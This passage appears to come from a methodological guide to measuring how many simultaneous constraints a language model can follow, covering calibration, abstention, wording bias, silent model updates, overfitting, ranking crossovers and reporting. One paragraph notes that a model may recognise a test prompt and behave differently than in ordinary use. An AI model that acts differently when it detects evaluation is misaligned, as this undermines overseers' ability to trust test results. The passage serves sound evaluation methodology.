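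Qwen was therefore good at choosing which answers to send but far too strict. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, compared with the 60% in the prompt. The researchers had picked 60% by trial and error, because looser wording made the model send almost everything and stricter wording made it withhold almost everything. The number changed how cautious the model was, but the model didn't apply it as a probability.

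The logit difference predicted abstention better than the picture's difficulty did (AUROC 0.840 versus 0.796). Kumaran and colleagues also compared Qwen's choices with an ideal rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences. The two agreed on 91.6% of trials, but much of this agreement could arise by chance, because two unrelated rules that each withhold 87.7% of answers would agree on about 78%. The researchers tested abstention on only one model and one task.

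### The missing pattern in complex scenes

The last experiment used CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with coloured objects. Qwen and Gemini had to determine whether two groups had the same number of objects or whether a certain object was present. The researchers made the task harder by blurring the pictures.

The logit difference still helped predict success at a given level of blur. Adding it to a prediction based on blur alone raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. Confidence on right answers rose as the pictures became clearer, but confidence on wrong answers didn't fall, as it would in the folded X. It stayed about flat in three of the four combinations of model and task, and rose when Qwen compared counts.

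Kumaran and colleagues don't count this against the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer and so isn't the signed evidence that the prediction assumes. The objection is fair, but it also means that the experiment couldn't have refuted the theory. The experiment shows only that confidence remained informative within a given level of blur.

### What carries over to constraint counts

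Constraint count is more like blur than contrast because it makes a task harder without favouring one of two answers, so a tester shouldn't expect signed evidence or a folded X. An essay also has no single pair of answers with logits to compare, so the tester needs another signal, such as stated confidence.

Two parts of the method do carry over. A tester can use within-level AUROC to check whether confidence predicts success among different prompts with the same number of constraints. The abstention test also works with any kind of answer. The tester asks the model whether to send or withhold each answer, then reports the share withheld and the success rates of both groups at each load. The share withheld matters because a model that withholds most of its good answers may have excellent accuracy on the rest and still be of little use.

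A tester who wants signed evidence can turn one constraint into a two-choice task. For example, the model could read texts of 80 to 120 words and say whether each one is over or under 100, though this tests how well it checks length rather than how well it writes to a set length.

No published study appears to have measured confidence at each constraint count. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* examined self-reports in a model trained on five constraints and lists larger sets as untested.

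The nearest equivalent is LifeEval, a test from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). The test gives a model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability, so difficulty changes in known steps while the task stays the same.

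At the hardest level, eleven models from 2024 and 2025 had an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. At the easiest level, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model can therefore pass the overconfidence point at a high load even if its confidence still separates successes from failures.

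Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A value of 0 means confidence keeps pace with the true probability, and a value near 1 means confidence barely changes as that probability changes. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.092. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the six others averaged 0.732, so results from older chat models may be a poor guide to how current models would do on long lists of constraints.

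Vasileva's benchmark could provide one such measurement with little extra work. It includes 444 prompts that no answer can satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". In some, the contradiction is hidden among four to eight constraints. She used these prompts to see which constraint a model violates, but a tester could also ask for the model's confidence. The probability of success is zero, so any confidence above zero is overconfidence, and the tester could check whether it grows with the number of constraints.

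## Checking a threshold before reporting it

The interval around a threshold covers only the chance variation that the tester measured. A threshold of 9.5 constraints with a narrow interval can still drop to 7 when someone rewords the instructions, the company updates the model, or the prompts come from real customers. A tester can check for each of these before publishing the threshold.

Most of the examples below use the model from the earlier worked example, which has a 5% lapse rate and a 50% threshold of 9.5 constraints. If a tester gives it 100 prompts at each of 1, 3, 6, 10, 16 and 25 constraints, the estimated threshold has a standard error of about 0.6 constraints.

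### Rephrase the prompts

A program that writes test prompts usually phrases each constraint the same way every time. If a model handles one of those phrasings badly, its success rate falls throughout the test, and adding more prompts doesn't correct the error.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, treat this as a bias in the estimate of ability. They split a model's score on a question into three parts:

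score = true success rate + wording effect + random error

The wording effect averages to zero over all natural ways of asking a question. But a benchmark's authors tend to write in one style, so the effects may not cancel across questions. To estimate the resulting bias, Jo and Wilson compared the original questions with many rephrased versions. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks, and the original wording biased the score in 38 of the 56 combinations, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the largest bias was 8 points.

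One adaptive test picks the most informative question, as in an adaptive item bank, but asks it in 20 wordings and uses the share of right answers. It needed only 4% to 27% of the questions to reach a precision similar to that of the full benchmark. However, the formula treats the 20 wordings as 20 independent answers. A model that doesn't know a fact will probably fail most of them, so the stated precision is likely overstated. The method also requires knowing the difficulty of every question in advance.

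In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine close variants of each IFEval prompt and counted a success only when a model passed the original and all nine variants. Qwen3-0.6B's success rate fell by 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%. GPT-5 had the smallest drop, 18.3%, from 95.9% to 78.4%.

These drops overstate the effect of wording, partly because a model has more chances to fail on ten prompts than on one. A model that passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Also, only three of the nine variants are pure rephrasings. Three add another constraint, and three change the task or an existing constraint, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. Both kinds of change can make the prompt more demanding. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings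 90.4% of the time, but it passed the original and all three versions with an added constraint 86.5% of the time.

A wording check should therefore keep the load constant. The tester can write five wordings of each constraint, run the same prompts with each wording and fit a curve to each set of answers. Thresholds between 8.9 and 10.1 would suggest that wording has little effect. If four wordings give about 9.5 and the fifth gives 6.5, the tester should read the fifth wording's failures, which may reveal an ambiguous phrase.

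The main test can then assign the wordings to prompts at random. If thresholds vary between wordings with a standard deviation of one constraint, a test of 600 prompts with a single wording has a total standard error of about 1.2 constraints, and adding prompts can't bring it below 1. Spreading the same 600 prompts across five wordings lowers the standard error to about 0.7.

Small changes in a number can matter as much as changes in phrasing. When Dong and colleagues raised a word limit from 50 to 800 in steps of 10, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose and fell sharply between neighbouring values. A tester who varies the strictness of one constraint should fit a curve through many levels rather than rely on the two nearest the threshold, which may be unusual.

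### Repeat the measurement

Measuring the threshold again with new prompts can show that the first result was off by chance or that its trials weren't independent. For the example model, two such measurements should differ by less than about 1.7 constraints 95% of the time. If they differ by more, the tester can rerun the old prompts. If the rerun gives the old threshold again, the new prompts probably differ in difficulty; otherwise, the model or its settings have probably changed.

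*RADE* (2026) recommends using the same combination of old and new prompts after an update and reporting the share of requests whose outcome changed. That share needs a baseline, because some outcomes change even without an update. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), running the same judge model twice on the same answers moved the total score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. A tester should therefore get a baseline by running the old version twice before the update and comparing the results.

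Daily scores are also easy to misread because they vary by chance. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly gave 16 models about 100 small tasks, such as decoding a word or reading a transit map. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped places between runs, but they averaged 73% and 72%, so the swap is weak evidence that either model changed. If each model has a 50% chance of passing each of a fifth of the tasks, two models with averages this close would trade places on more than a third of days. A July trial gives a better example of a real change. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI then reported that it had changed the model.

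A product name alone doesn't identify the model a tester measured. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that five of nine AI companies document identifiers that fix an exact version. Others may replace a model without changing its name, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-chat". None of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one in its published evaluations. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed makes answers more repeatable but doesn't fix the version.

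To detect changes in hosted models, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 of them every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. None were in the 19 models that OpenAI hosted itself, but OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to change once on Microsoft's Azure service. At GPT-4.1's prices, this hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents per model per year.

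The method works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, and it can't show whether a change affects instruction following. But a tester can run it before and after a threshold test and repeat the test if the probabilities have shifted.

The record should also include reasoning effort, sampling settings, tools and the system prompt. More reasoning effort usually helped the models that Dong and colleagues tested, but it sometimes hurt Qwen3-32B. Giving a model a persona in the system prompt lowered its rate of passing all ten versions by up to 8.2%.

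### Look for effects of training

A model may do well on a public test because its training included the prompts or similar ones. Newly generated prompts prevent a model from relying on memorized answers, but they don't remove the advantage of having practised the same types of constraint.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) showed how much practice can matter in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained a small model, Tülu 3 8B, by rewarding it for satisfying constraints, including IFEval's 25 types. Its score rose from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval, and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench, their own benchmark of 58 other types. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar constraints, but the model still satisfied fewer than half of them.

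Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. This is plausible, but some of the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores comes from difficulty, because they deliberately chose hard constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Their experiment with number ranges is a cleaner test of overfitting because the constraint types stay the same. Models trained on one range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on another range than models trained on that other range.

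A tester can check whether familiarity with the constraint types raises a threshold by measuring it separately for familiar types and newly invented ones. The two sets should be about equally hard when a model gets one constraint at a time. If the familiar types still give a much higher threshold, the tester should report both figures and not treat the higher one as a general limit. Testers can repeat the check on later models if they keep some constraint types and number ranges unpublished.

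A model may also detect that a prompt is a test and answer differently from how it would in ordinary use. For example, a request for a poem with 16 odd restrictions looks artificial. To check for this, the tester can put the same constraints into ordinary-looking requests and compare the thresholds. If the model's written reasoning is available, the tester can also search it for remarks about being tested. If success rates differ between answers with and without such remarks, that only suggests an effect, because strange prompts may both draw more remarks and be harder.

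### Compare models at more than one percentage

The ranking of two models can depend on the percentage that defines the threshold, as with o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in the keyword test. This happens when their curves cross. For example, two invented models with no lapses both follow the logarithmic logistic curve, but one is steep (*m* = 12, *b* = 4) and the other is shallow (*m* = 16, *b* = 1.5), so their curves cross.

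| Target success rate | Steep model | Shallow model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.9 constraints | 3.7 |
| 80% | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Two thirds | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 17.0 | 40.3 |

The steep model ranks first at any target above two thirds, and the shallow model ranks first at lower targets. A company advertising the shallow model could truthfully report a 50% threshold a third higher than the steep model's.

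If the fitted slopes are very different, the curves may cross within the range that matters. The tester should choose the target before seeing the results, based on how serious a failure would be, and publish both curves or at least two thresholds for each model. Near the crossing, the models' order may be due to chance. At 70%, the thresholds are 9.7 and 9.1 constraints, which are too close to separate reliably with 600 prompts per model.

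Both models should receive the same prompts in the same wordings. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change, such as a typo or extra line breaks, altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, although one swap between two nearly equal models was enough to count. The tester can check whether the gap between two thresholds is reliable by resampling the shared prompts, then refitting both curves and recording the gap each time.

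### Test the threshold on real prompts

A repeatable threshold may still fail to predict what happens in use. To check a new test, psychologists often start by comparing it with an existing one. Their standard is that two independently built tests of the same ability should give strongly correlated scores, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies it to AI.

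There is a little evidence of this kind for constraint counts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked in the same order on Vasileva's test of mixed constraints and Arize's keyword test. But the order of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the thresholds differed by a factor of several hundred. Such tests may rank models the same way even when they give very different estimates of how many instructions each model can follow.

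Agreement between two artificial tests also doesn't show that either predicts failures in real use. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging evaluations of agents by how well a ranking on the test predicts the ranking on other tasks. No published study appears to have done this for a threshold based on artificial constraints. A tester could do it in four steps:

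1. Collect real prompts that the model hasn't seen in the test. Dong and colleagues list several public sets, including WildIFEval, which has about 12,000 requests from users of the website Chatbot Arena.
2. Count the constraints in each prompt and use the fitted curve to predict the success rate at each count.
3. Run the prompts and score them with the same pass criterion, using a judge model where a program can't check a constraint.
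4. Compare the predicted and observed rates.

Suppose the tester finds 100 suitable prompts at each of three counts.

| Constraints | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 71% |
| 8 | 58% | 46% |
| 12 | 39% | 30% |

The artificial test overestimated success on real prompts, but success fell at a similar pace in both. The 50% threshold for real prompts is about 7.4 constraints, and the developer should use that figure. If the observed rate had stayed at 50% for all three constraint counts, something other than the number of constraints would be causing most of the failures, and the threshold would be of little use for planning.

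A tester who has results from ten or more models can also check whether the threshold predicts the models' success on real prompts better than an ordinary benchmark score does. If it doesn't, the benchmark is the better choice because it takes less work.

A model's accuracy can also depend on how people reach it. Testers normally use an API, which lets a program send prompts directly, but many people use a chatbot website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and changing the API's settings didn't reliably close the gap. They couldn't confirm that both routes used exactly the same model, and none of their nine benchmarks tests instruction following. If instruction following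 showed the same gap, the example model's 50% threshold would be about 0.7 constraints lower on the website.

Some instructions can't be tested by checking only the final text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually. The answer may look the same whether or not the model did so. To test instructions like this, the tester needs a log of the model's actions.

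### What to report

The table can serve as a checklist, with an invented model to show the level of detail.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model X, version of November 3, 2026; tested December 1, 2026 |
| Settings | API; temperature 1; medium reasoning effort; no tools; no system prompt; limit of 8,000 output tokens |
| Load | Number of constraints, drawn at random from 40 types that never contradict one another; levels 1, 3, 6, 10, 16 and 25 |
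| Pass criterion | A program finds every constraint satisfied; refusals and unfinished answers count as failures |
| Independent prompts | 600 (100 per level), each with a different task and run once; five wordings assigned at random |
| Curve | Logarithmic logistic; guess rate fixed at 0 |
| 50% threshold | 9.5 constraints (95% interval 8.4 to 10.7) |
| 80% threshold | 4.3 constraints (3.5 to 5.4) |
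| Slope | *b* = 2.0 (1.5 to 2.5); success falls by about 5 percentage points per constraint near the 50% threshold |
| Lapse rate | 5% (0% to 10%) |
| Checks | 8.9 to 10.1 across wordings; 9.1 with 600 new prompts; 7.4 on real prompts |

An abstract has room for only part of this, for example that Model X satisfied every constraint in half of its answers when artificial prompts had 9.5 constraints (95% interval 8.4 to 10.7) and when real prompts had about 7.4.
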